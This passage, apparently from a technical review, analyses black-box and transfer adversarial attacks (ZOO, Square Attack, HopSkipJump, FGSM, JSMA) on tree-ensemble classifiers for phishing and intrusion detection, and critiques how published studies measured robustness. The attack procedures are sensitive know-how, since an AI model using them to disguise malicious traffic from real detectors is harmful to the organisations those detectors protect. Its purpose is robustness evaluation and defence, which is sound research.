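Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, showed how to run a gradient attack without seeing inside the model. The attack estimates the slope of a function f along one feature from two queries, one with the feature raised by a tiny amount h and one with it lowered by h:

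slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The function f measures how far the original label is ahead, as the log of its score minus the log of the best other score. The attack adds the squared L2 size of the perturbation, so that it looks for a small change. It then works as follows:

1. Pick a feature at random.
2. Estimate the slope along that feature, with h = 0.0001.
3. Move the feature in the direction that lowers the total.
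4. Repeat with another feature.

The attack works on one feature or a small batch of features at a time because estimating the slope for every feature takes many queries. For an image network with 268,203 input values, it would take 536,406 queries.

### Why the slope is zero inside a leaf box

The method assumes that the score changes smoothly, and a tree's score does not. Take the earlier tree that gives label A if x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.30, and label B otherwise. Suppose its A leaf reports a probability of 0.9 for A and its B leaves report 0.2. With x₂ at 0.20, the estimates for x₁ are:

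| x₁ | h | Score at x₁ + h | Score at x₁ − h | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.49995 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −3,500 |
| 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −7 |

At 0.46 both queries fall in the same leaf box, so the difference is exactly zero, although the boundary is only 0.04 away. The estimate is useful only if a threshold lies between the two queries. Taking logs doesn't help, because equal scores have equal logs.

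A slope of zero doesn't indicate whether the attack should move a feature up or down. Depending on the program, the feature stays where it is or moves in a direction set by rounding errors. A random direction is as likely to favor the correct label as to work against it. If an attacker needs to move ten features in the right directions, random choices get all ten right once in 1,024 tries on average.

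A wider h would reach the threshold, as the last row shows. Searching on the distance to the boundary also avoids the problem. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) measures that distance along a given direction. From (0.46, 0.20), the distance is 0.05 in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and 0.044 in the direction (0.9, 0.44). The difference shows that turning towards x₁ shortens the distance, even though every query returned only a label. The attack fooled boosted trees with very small perturbations, within 30,000 queries per input.

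### Square Attack: keeping the random changes that help

Square Attack needs no slopes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search. For an L∞ perturbation of size ε, the steps are:

1. Move every feature up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick some of the features and set each to +ε or −ε from its original value.
3. Query the model. Keep the new version if the original label's lead has shrunk, and discard it otherwise.
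4. Repeat, changing fewer features at a time, until the label changes or the queries run out.

On the earlier forest of three one-test trees, which vote for A if x₁ ≤ 0.50, x₁ ≤ 0.58 and x₂ ≤ 0.30, an attack with ε = 0.11 might go like this:

| Change from (0.46, 0.20) | New input | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| both down | (0.35, 0.09) | 3 |
| x₁ up, x₂ down | (0.57, 0.09) | 2 |
| both up | (0.57, 0.31) | 1 |

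The attack keeps each change because it lowers the vote for A, and the third query returns label B. ZOO with its usual h would have estimated a slope of zero for both features.

Moving a feature by the full ε suits trees because it crosses every threshold within reach on that side at once, but it can also jump over a narrow box. If a tree gives label B only when 0.44 < x₁ ≤ 0.45, an attack that starts at x₁ = 0.46 with ε = 0.03 tries only 0.43 and 0.49 and misses the box. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* argues that such misses are unlikely when ε is small. It uses a similar search for boosted trees, the cube attack, which changes a random subset of features at each step.

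Square Attack changes square blocks of neighbouring pixels. On one image network, it needed 73 queries on average with square blocks, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the way such networks process small patches of an image. The columns of a table have no such neighbourhoods, so this advantage does not apply to tabular data.

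### HopSkipJump: following the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use labels alone. Their attack starts from an input that already has the wrong label, made by blending random noise into the original, and brings it closer:

1. Search along the line to the original, halving the interval each time, until the input is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Take many small random steps from there and record the label after each. Average the steps, counting those that give the original label as negative. The result points away from the original label's region.
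3. Move in that direction, halving the move until the label is wrong.
4. Return to step 1.

In the two-feature tree, suppose the attack on (0.46, 0.20) starts from (0.66, 0.40). The line between these points meets the boundary at (0.50, 0.24), an L2 distance of 0.057 from the original point. Small steps from there change the label only through x₁, so the average direction is along x₁. The attack moves 0.057 in that direction, then searches the line back to the original point and reaches the boundary at about (0.50, 0.217), a distance of 0.043. The smallest possible distance is 0.04.

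If the attack starts from (0.46, 0.40) instead, it reaches the boundary at x₂ = 0.30. A small step there changes the label only if it changes x₂, so the attack can stay at a distance of 0.10 and never find the nearer wall. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of label-only attacks on tree ensembles, whose boundaries have many such walls and corners. The theory behind HopSkipJump assumes a smooth boundary.

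The attack also needs many queries. On one image network, the median L∞ perturbation was 0.023 after 1,000 queries and 0.005 after 20,000. Categorical features are a further difficulty because a small random step may not produce a valid category. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a label-only attack that moves between valid values and favours the most influential features. This attack succeeded on more than 90% of inputs across models ranging from classical classifiers to systems based on language models.

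### Three attacks on four security datasets

Rajhans and Khawarey (July 2026) compared the three attacks on random forests and XGBoost in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They used four datasets:

| Data | Task | Records used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | fake websites | 10,000 | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | network intrusion | 82,332 | 43 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | attacks on connected devices | 40,000 | 10 |
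| HIKARI-2021 | attacks in encrypted traffic | 20,000 | 83 |

On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, each ensemble had 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 in the random forest and six in XGBoost. On the other two datasets, each had 100 trees, with a maximum depth of eight in the random forest and five in XGBoost. The researchers scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tested ten evenly spaced L∞ perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3.

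They summarised the results in a Robustness Index, the accuracy averaged over perturbation sizes:

RI = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

If an attack never succeeds, the index equals ordinary accuracy. The index does not show how accuracy changes as the perturbation grows. A model with 50% accuracy at every perturbation size scores 0.5, and so does one whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 10%.

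| Data | Model | Ordinary accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
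| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely affected XGBoost, while Square Attack lowered the same model's score to 0.362 with far fewer queries. ZOO used 20 × (number of features + 1) queries per input at each perturbation size, which came to 980 here, and Square Attack used 150.

The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost is the best-supported result in the study. Over five random seeds, the gap averaged between 0.534 and 0.575 on the four datasets, with standard deviations of at most 0.035.

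Rajhans and Khawarey attribute ZOO's greater success against forests to smoother boundaries, because a forest averages its trees. A forest's score is still constant between thresholds, though. The forests may simply have had more thresholds for ZOO to stumble on, since a tree 12 levels deep can hold up to 4,095 tests and a tree six levels deep only 63. Averaging did not protect the evaluation on UNSW-NB15 either, where ZOO overstated the forest's index by 0.622, the largest gap between ZOO and Square Attack in the table. (Two other passages of the study give the forest's ZOO score there as 0.949, which would make the gap larger still.)

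HopSkipJump also made some models look much more robust than they were. It ran for eight rounds of 20 random steps, while its designers used at least 100 steps per round in their experiments. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that the attack works less well when there are many features. It came close to Square Attack on the dataset with ten features, but it fell furthest behind it on UNSW-NB15, which has fewer features than two of the other datasets.

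### Would more queries have rescued ZOO?

To find out, Rajhans and Khawarey varied ZOO's budget in two ways. They first let it estimate slopes for 12%, 25%, 50% or all of the features. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970, while the forest's fell from 0.957 to 0.926. When they then raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 and the forest's fell from 0.843 to 0.820. The second test used 50 inputs, so XGBoost's 0.920 is 46 out of 50, the score to expect if ZOO changed none of its correct answers.

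On UNSW-NB15, estimating more slopes lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above its 0.299 under Square Attack. Increasing the number of steps did not steadily lower the index.

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat regions. Their tests support this only for narrow differences, because both varied the number of differences ZOO took but not the distance between its queries. In the worked example, widening h from 0.0001 to 0.05 was enough to reveal the threshold.

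### Forest or XGBoost?

Whether XGBoost or the random forest looks more robust depends on the attack. Under ZOO, XGBoost does better on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, which gave the lowest index in every row, the forest does better on phishing, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, and XGBoost does better on UNSW-NB15. The forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 dropped almost to zero once perturbations exceeded 0.167.

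Only the phishing and UNSW-NB15 differences are large. The scores for ZOO and Square Attack come from 300 test inputs, and those for HopSkipJump from 120. With 300 inputs, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the forest's lead of 0.022 on NF-ToN-IoT could easily be chance, and its lead of 0.054 on HIKARI-2021 is uncertain. Each score also comes from a single run. When the researchers measured the phishing models again, as a baseline for retraining, the forest scored 0.769 instead of 0.793 and XGBoost 0.372 instead of 0.362. The five-seed test checked only the gap between attacks on XGBoost, not the difference between XGBoost and the forest.

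XGBoost's collapse on the phishing data is also hard to explain from the description of the features. Rajhans and Khawarey say all 48 have two or three possible values. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its two values are at least two standard deviations apart, and a threshold midway between them is at least one standard deviation from each. With three evenly spaced values, a threshold midway between neighboring values is at least half a standard deviation from each. A perturbation of 0.3 is too small to cross either threshold.

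The successful attacks must therefore have used finer-grained features or thresholds very close to recorded values. The researchers do mention URL features with a wide range of values. If the threshold positions are responsible, part of XGBoost's low score comes from where the software places a threshold within a gap, as with C4.5's default rule.

### Is the neural network more robust?

The study also includes white-box attacks on a small neural network with two hidden layers, using two of the datasets. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature once by the full ε in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε.

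| Data | Network, ordinary accuracy | Network, FGSM | Forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.793 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.774 | 0.692 | 0.184 | 0.299 |

The network scores between the two ensembles on the phishing data and far above both on UNSW-NB15. Its lower ordinary accuracy does not explain this order, because it keeps these positions when each index is divided by ordinary accuracy. On phishing, the resulting ratios are 0.81 for the forest, 0.71 for the network and 0.37 for XGBoost. On UNSW-NB15, they are 0.89 for the network, 0.31 for XGBoost and 0.19 for the forest.

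But the three models did not face the same attack. Rajhans and Khawarey did not test the network with black-box attacks because they consider white-box attacks strictly stronger on a model with gradients. A particular white-box attack may still be weak, even though an attacker with full knowledge can do anything a black-box attacker can. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network under L2 perturbations of up to 2.0. White-box PGD with 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

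The attacks on the security network also appear to have been weak. PGD refines FGSM and should do more damage, yet the network scored higher under PGD, with 0.725 on phishing and 0.733 on UNSW-NB15. This is largely because PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.10, although the attack was allowed 0.30. When the researchers raised the step size from 0.005 to 0.10, the UNSW-NB15 index fell from 0.776 to 0.674, below the 0.713 under FGSM in the same test.

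That 0.713 also differs from the 0.692 in the main results, and the phishing figure changes from 0.610 to 0.677. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute these differences to different samples of test inputs. The network's UNSW-NB15 scores of 0.692 and 0.733 also appear in their earlier *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), which lists 42 features and an ordinary accuracy of 0.74. The data may therefore have differed slightly between the network and the trees.

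All these scores are only upper limits. The network's lead on UNSW-NB15 is large enough to justify a proper test that runs Square Attack on all three models with the same inputs and number of queries.

### How to catch a weak attack

Researchers encountered the same problem earlier with neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine published defences relied on gradients that were misleading or unusable to an attacker, and that other attacks could get around them. A tree ensemble has unusable gradients even without a designed defence, so an ordinary ensemble can look well defended when tested only with a weak attack.

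A common check is to run the attack for longer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises that doubling the number of iterations should not raise the success rate, and notes that black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. This check detects an attack that stopped too early, as HopSkipJump may have done here. It does not detect ZOO's failure on the phishing data, where XGBoost's score stayed flat however many queries ZOO had, because the score can be flat either when an attack has found everything there is to find or when it is finding nothing.

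An evaluation therefore needs attacks that work in different ways. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of a defence called Sabre, lists recommended tests that Sabre's designers had skipped or failed. One is to include an attack without gradients and one that uses only labels. Another is to try random noise of the same size, which an attack should clearly beat. Iterative attacks should also beat single-step ones, but the default PGD does not do so on the security network. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five usual signs of misleading gradients do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still have misleading gradients.

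For trees, Rajhans and Khawarey recommend Square Attack as the main test, with HopSkipJump as a supplement. Anyone using ZOO can also count how many of its slope estimates are exactly zero, and increase h if most are. Adversarial examples found at a smaller perturbation size remain valid at larger sizes, so keeping them ensures that measured accuracy never rises as the allowed perturbation grows. An input should count as robust at a given size only if every attack has failed on it.

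The most direct check is to compare the attack with an exact one on a model small enough for both. Zhang and colleagues did this for boosted trees, with these average L∞ perturbations:

| Data | Exact attack | Cube attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.530 | 0.256 |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.074 |
| Ten digits | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.117 |
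| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

HopSkipJump's average perturbation was within about 15% of the exact average on the breast cancer data, but over eight times the exact average on the digits and almost 30 times on web spam. The cube attack came closer on the digits and web spam, but its average was more than twice the exact one on breast cancer. Because an attack's accuracy can vary this much between datasets, the comparison with the exact answer needs repeating for each one.

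## Perturbations crafted on one model and tried on another

Most comparisons of trees with other classifiers on intrusion data use transfer attacks, with perturbations crafted on a surrogate model. The surrogate is nearly always a small neural network, because the two usual methods, FGSM and JSMA, both require a gradient.

### How FGSM and JSMA work

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. If J(x, y) is the loss, a measure of that error on an input x with the right label y, the altered input is

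x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The perturbation uses only the sign of each component of the gradient ∇ₓ J. Papernot and colleagues point out that this is the most damaging L∞ perturbation of its size for logistic regression. On a deeper network, it only approximates the most damaging perturbation.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few features as possible. It needs the slope of every class score Fⱼ along every feature xᵢ, a table known as the Jacobian. From this it works out how useful each feature is for reaching a chosen wrong label t. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, give the saliency of feature i as

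- 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σₖ≠ₜ ∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ > 0
- (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σₖ≠ₜ ∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ| otherwise

A feature scores highly if raising it helps the wrong label and hurts the others. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the saliency of every feature.
2. Raise the feature with the highest saliency by a fixed amount, θ.
3. Stop if the network now gives label t, or if the share of changed features has reached a limit, γ.

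The two attacks affect a tree in different ways. The earlier tree gives label A if x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.30, and B otherwise. Suppose the inputs also have a third feature, which the tree never tests. The tree gives the input (0.46, 0.20, 0.60) label A. Suppose also that a surrogate network's probability for B has slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9 along the three features. The probabilities for A and B add up to 1, so the slopes for A are the same with the signs reversed, and the saliencies are 0.25, 0 and 0.81.

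| Attack on the surrogate | New input | Tree's label |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | (0.49, 0.17, 0.63) | A |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | (0.51, 0.15, 0.65) | B |
| JSMA, one step with θ = 0.3 | (0.46, 0.20, 0.90) | A |

FGSM moves every feature, including those the tree tests, so a large enough ε is likely to push some of them across the tree's thresholds. JSMA changes the features that matter most to the network. If the tree does not test those features, its prediction stays the same even if the network misclassifies the input.

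### Handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues ran the first broad test of transfer that included a decision tree. They trained five models on 50,000 images of handwritten digits: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. They crafted a set of perturbed images on each model and tested every set on all five models.

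They used FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, against the deep network and logistic regression. They also used it against the nearest-neighbour classifier, after replacing its hard choice of the closest case with a smooth weighting so that it had a gradient. They moved each image straight towards the decision boundary for the support vector machine, and used their search for a nearby leaf for the tree.

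The decision tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images, depending on the model they were crafted on, while the deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Each range covers all five sets of images, including the set crafted on the model being tested, so the highest figure may not involve transfer. Images crafted on logistic regression fooled the tree 87.42% and the support vector machine 91.43% of the time.

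Even the least successful set of examples crafted on other models fooled the decision tree almost half the time, so such examples do transfer to trees. The nearest-neighbour classifier was fairly resistant. Yang and colleagues class both as non-parametric, so a claim that examples crafted on other models fail on non-parametric classifiers holds, at most, for nearest neighbours.

The perturbations crafted on the tree were much smaller than the rest, so they might be expected to fool the other models less often. Comparing how well two sets transfer is fair only if their perturbations are about the same size.

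Transfer may also explain less of the tree's high error rates than it appears to. Much of a digit image is black (pixel value 0), and a shift of 0.25 moves a black pixel past any threshold between 0 and 0.25. Random noise of the same size might therefore have made the tree misclassify many images too. The rates also include images that the tree would have misclassified without any perturbation.

Papernot and colleagues also tested an ensemble in which the five different models voted. It misclassified up to 44.14% of the images, with the highest error rate on those crafted on logistic regression. Because this ensemble was not a random forest, its result provides little evidence about a vote among many trees.

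In a separate experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind, each on a different set of 10,000 images, and tested examples crafted on one model against the other four of its kind. With logistic regression, more than 94% of the examples transferred. The rate was at least 49% for deep networks and generally lower for trees, support vector machines and nearest neighbours. They suggest that trees may resist transfer because they have no gradient. Another possible explanation is that the attack makes a tiny change to move an image into a nearby leaf of one particular tree, and a tree trained on other images probably has different thresholds.

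*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports a similar pattern for data from body-worn sensors. Examples crafted on a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier transferred less well than examples crafted with gradients. For trees, this was true of both the exact region-based attack and the older search. An exact attack stops just past the target model's decision boundary, so a second model with a slightly different boundary may still classify the example correctly.

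### Copying the target first

An attacker may have no training data to build a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues started with just 100 images and labeled them with the target model. They trained a surrogate on the labeled images, used its gradient to make an altered copy of each image, and labeled the copies with the target too. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds bring it to 800 images.

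After nine rounds, a neural network trained in this way gave the same labels as the target on 78% to 82% of test images when the target was another network, logistic regression, a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour classifier. It matched the decision tree on only 63%, and a logistic regression surrogate matched the tree on 38%. The tree was the easiest model to fool even though it was the hardest to copy. A surrogate doesn't have to reproduce a tree's boundary closely if the perturbations crafted on it are large enough to cross many of the tree's thresholds.

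The researchers also attacked two commercial services, using FGSM with ε = 0.3 on logistic regression surrogates built with 800 queries. The model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and the one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's documentation described its model as logistic regression, and Google had not disclosed its method, so neither result can count as evidence about trees.

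### J48 and random forest in a power grid

Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) attacked J48 and random forest classifiers for intrusion detection in their preprint *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*. They published a revised version in a journal under the same title (2021). In the preprint, the forest's score fell by 16 percentage points and J48's by 20. In the journal version, the forest's fell by 6 points and J48's by 11.

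The data came from a scaled-down power system with two generators and four relays that open and close circuit breakers. Each record has 128 features, most of them electrical measurements such as voltages, currents and their phase angles. There were 55,663 malicious records and 22,714 benign ones, with natural faults counted as benign. Anthi and colleagues used 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing. They trained both classifiers in Weka and left J48 unpruned.

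Anthi and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider, such as a chief network engineer, who has the data and knows the features but not the exact detector. The attacker trains a neural network and runs JSMA on it to disguise malicious records as benign. The researchers altered only the malicious test records. They tried many combinations of θ and γ, and report the falls for the worst combination they found for each classifier.

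They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious records that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 once for malicious records and once for benign ones, then averaged the two, weighting each class by its number of records.

#### What happened to the malicious records

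For a power company, the figure that matters most here is the recall on malicious records. The journal version prints the counts from which to calculate it. There are 3,596 malicious records in each row:

| Model | JSMA setting | Malicious records flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | none | 1,930 | 54% |
| Forest | θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 | 1,206 | 34% |
| Forest | θ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 2,206 | 61% |
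| J48 | none | 2,013 | 56% |
| J48 | θ = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 984 | 27% |
| J48 | θ = 0.6, γ = 0.1 | 2,455 | 68% |

At the worst settings, recall fell by 20 points for the forest and by 29 for J48. The reported losses of 6 and 11 points are much smaller because they are based on a weighted average, and 71% of the test records were benign ones that the attack did not change.

After the attack, the tables appear to swap the forest's and J48's counts for benign records. Before the attack, the forest raised 3,433 false alarms and J48 raised 3,736. Afterwards, the tables give 3,736 for the forest and 3,433 for J48, although neither figure should have changed. The forest's attacked F1 of 0.55, given in the text, matches 3,433 false alarms but not 3,736, and J48's best score of 0.63 requires 3,736. The malicious rows, and the recalls above, are probably right. If the whole tables had been swapped, the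 forest would have lost more than J48, but the scores in the text would not fit. A discrepancy remains in J48's counts at its worst setting, which give an F1 of 0.51, a fall of about eight points from 0.60, not 11.

The weighting also explains much of the gap between the two versions. In the preprint, 71% of the test records were malicious, so the same loss of recall moves the average much further. The clean scores there were 0.67 for the forest and 0.66 for J48. Working back from these scores and the false alarms, recall must have been about 84% and 76% before the attack. It was 56% and 45% afterwards, a loss of about 27 points for the forest and 31 for J48. (The preprint prints the forest's attacked F1 as 0.57, but its counts give 0.51, which matches the reported fall of 16 points.)

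#### Two detectors that were already failing

In cross-validation on the training data, the forest in the journal version had an F1 of 0.94 and J48 had 0.87. On the clean test data they scored 0.61 and 0.60. A detector that labelled every test record benign would also have scored 0.60.

Such a collapse is strange, and something other than the attack had apparently gone wrong with the test. The researchers split the data at random, so the test set should resemble the training set. The task is also not that hard. *Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*, by da Silva Júnior, Quincozes and colleagues, reports F1 scores of roughly 90% for a random forest and 80% to 85% for a decision tree on a held-out part of the same power-grid data.

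One possible culprit is visible in the preprint's example of an altered record. With θ and γ both at 0.1, four feature values change as follows:

| Original | After JSMA |
|---|---|
| 0.764515 | 0.765 |
| 0.361399 | 0.361 |
| 0.008482 | 0.00848 |
| 0.026826 | 0.0268 |

Each new value is the old one rounded to three significant figures, whereas a JSMA step with θ = 0.1 should change a feature by 0.1. If the software that saved the altered records also rounded them, part of the measured damage may be due to rounding. J48 could be especially sensitive to rounding because its default rule puts thresholds exactly on recorded values. The example covers only a few features of one record, so it cannot show how much of the damage rounding caused.

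The effect of the settings is erratic too. Some combinations made both classifiers better at detecting the malicious records (see the table of recalls). This can happen because a change that makes a record look benign to the neural network may move it deeper into a region that the tree labels malicious. An attacker who could test each record on the real detector would keep the original whenever the altered version was worse at evading detection. Without such access, the attacker could not know which setting to choose.

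#### Retraining on the altered records

Anthi and colleagues then added some of the altered records to the training data and retrained both classifiers. In the journal version, they drew ten random samples, each with 10% of the altered records from the most damaging setting, and averaged the results of the ten retrained models. The forest improved at all the remaining JSMA settings, while J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them. The best scores were 0.76 for the forest and 0.80 for J48, which were 11 and 17 points above their highest scores under attack before retraining. They conclude that the forest is more robust.

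These gains must come partly from fewer false alarms on unaltered benign records. Even if the original J48 had flagged every altered record, its 3,736 false alarms would have limited its F1 to 0.71. The original forest's limit would have been 0.74. Both retrained models exceeded these limits. Retraining may have repaired whatever had made the detectors fail on the clean test.

Some test data also leaked into training, because the altered records used in training were versions of records in the test set. Other versions of the same records, made with different settings, remained in the test. In the journal's example, θ = γ = 0.1 and θ = γ = 0.5 produce identical values for all five features shown. A classifier can score well on near copies of its training cases without becoming harder to fool.

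The study still provides modest evidence that J48 lost more detections than the forest under this attack. Its results cannot rank trees against other classifiers because Anthi and colleagues attacked only these two models. For the preprint, they also tried to train a support vector machine and a boosted rule learner, but stopped both after about two days without a result.

### The same grid with other models

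Da Silva Júnior and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing seven classifiers with scikit-learn's default settings: a support vector machine, nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a random forest and three boosted ensembles. They assumed an attacker who steals the training set, trains a neural network on it, and uses the network to alter the malicious test records. The attacks were FGSM with ε = 0.08 and JSMA with θ = γ = 0.1.

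On the power-grid data, the ranking of the classifiers depended on the attack. After FGSM, the single tree had the highest F1 of all seven, although the forest also stayed above 75%. After JSMA, the forest did best, at about 95%, up from about 90% without any attack. The support vector machine started at under 70% and improved under both attacks.

The test was repeated on ERENO, a dataset of messages between devices in an electrical substation. FGSM raised the scores of all four ensembles to about 99% and left the tree at about 95%, while nearest neighbours and the support vector machine scored around 75%. JSMA did not lower the scores of the tree or the ensembles either.

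A score that rises under attack means the perturbations made malicious records easier to detect. It doesn't make the classifier robust, since the attacker can send the unaltered record instead. Averaged over the two datasets, the ensembles scored 0.82 after FGSM and 0.85 after JSMA, compared with 0.78 for the single classifiers after either attack. But these averages reflect both how well a classifier performs without an attack and how well it resists one, and they include attacks that raised the score.

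*Investigando o Impacto de Amostras Adversárias na Detecção de Intrusões*, an earlier study of the same data by Espindola da Silva, Miani and Zarpelão, attacked J48, a random forest and a neural network. According to the summary by da Silva Júnior and colleagues, FGSM did more damage on average than JSMA, though JSMA changed the records less and might be harder to notice. The attacks also grew stronger when the attacker had more data or knew the target's structure. The effect of knowing the structure matters for any comparison that uses a neural surrogate, because a neural target resembles the surrogate more than a tree does.

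### Network traffic

Pacheco and Sun, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, made a fuller comparison on two sets of network traffic. UNSW-NB15 has ten classes (normal traffic and nine kinds of attack) and 206 features after each category is turned into its own yes-or-no feature. Bot-IoT covers attacks on connected devices and has five classes and 65 features. Pacheco and Sun crafted perturbations on a neural network and tried them on a support vector machine, a decision tree and a random forest, averaging the results over ten runs. They used FGSM, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 size. The attacks treated yes-or-no features as continuous, so many of the altered records could not occur in real traffic.

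The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each target lost:

| Data | Attack | Features changed, on average | Support vector machine | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | JSMA | 11% | 35 | 10 | 1 |
| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 78% | 44 | 40 | 30 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Carlini–Wagner | 65% | 37 | 46 | 32 |
| Bot-IoT | JSMA | 43% | 46 | 51 | 13 |
| Bot-IoT | FGSM | 52% | 54 | 51 | 52 |
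| Bot-IoT | Carlini–Wagner | 65% | 46 | 34 | 39 |

The forest lost the least in four of the six rows, and Pacheco and Sun call it the most resilient of the three. Its advantage is large only under JSMA. When an attack changes most of the features, the forest loses at least 30 points. On Bot-IoT, the single tree does slightly better than the forest under both FGSM and Carlini–Wagner.

This fits how the attacks work. On UNSW-NB15, JSMA changed about 22 features per record, chosen for their effect on the neural network. Many of the forest's trees may not have tested those features, or may have tested them at thresholds the changes were too small to cross. FGSM changed about 162 features, so it had far more chances to cross a threshold in each tree. The neural network and the decision tree appear to rely on some of the same features, since the tree lost 10 points under JSMA on UNSW-NB15 and 51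 on Bot-IoT.

The ranking can also depend on the measure. Pacheco and Sun report that under JSMA on Bot-IoT, the tree lost 51 points of accuracy and the forest lost 13. They also report AUC, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate one class from the rest, regardless of the cut-off. The tree's AUC did not fall, but the forest's fell by 49 points.

The neural network lost between 33 and 53 percentage points of accuracy. This loss cannot be used to compare it with the trees, because the network faced perturbations designed for it, while the other models faced perturbations designed for a different model.

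#### Other intrusion datasets

Older work on NSL-KDD, a dataset derived from network traffic recorded in 1998, also found forests more robust than linear models to a transferred JSMA attack. Pacheco and Sun cite a 2017 study by Rigaki and Elragal in which the attack, which changed about 6% of the features, lowered accuracy by 27% for a linear support vector machine and by 18% for a random forest.

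*Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Haroon, 2022) compared six classifiers on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The FGSM and JSMA examples were crafted on a neural network. Accuracy fell by 25% to 30% on average. Nearest neighbours did best against FGSM, and the random forest did best against JSMA on CICIDS2017. Naive Bayes did worst overall.

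Nearest neighbours did better than the forest under FGSM, and in the digit experiment it also resisted transferred examples much better than the tree did. A nearest-neighbour classifier combines all the features in a single distance, so many small shifts have to bring the record closer to a case of another class before the label changes, whereas a tree's label can change when one feature crosses one threshold. But FGSM examples crafted on a network don't test the perturbations that would hurt nearest neighbours most.

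Haroon also retrained the classifiers on altered records. Accuracy recovered when the same attack produced the training and test examples, and the decision tree did best of the six against JSMA on all three datasets. Accuracy dropped again when the classifiers were trained on one attack and tested on the other. A tree can add thresholds that isolate the altered records it has seen without moving its other boundaries farther from the data. Recovery against a familiar attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, which is another reason to be cautious about the retraining results of Anthi and colleagues.

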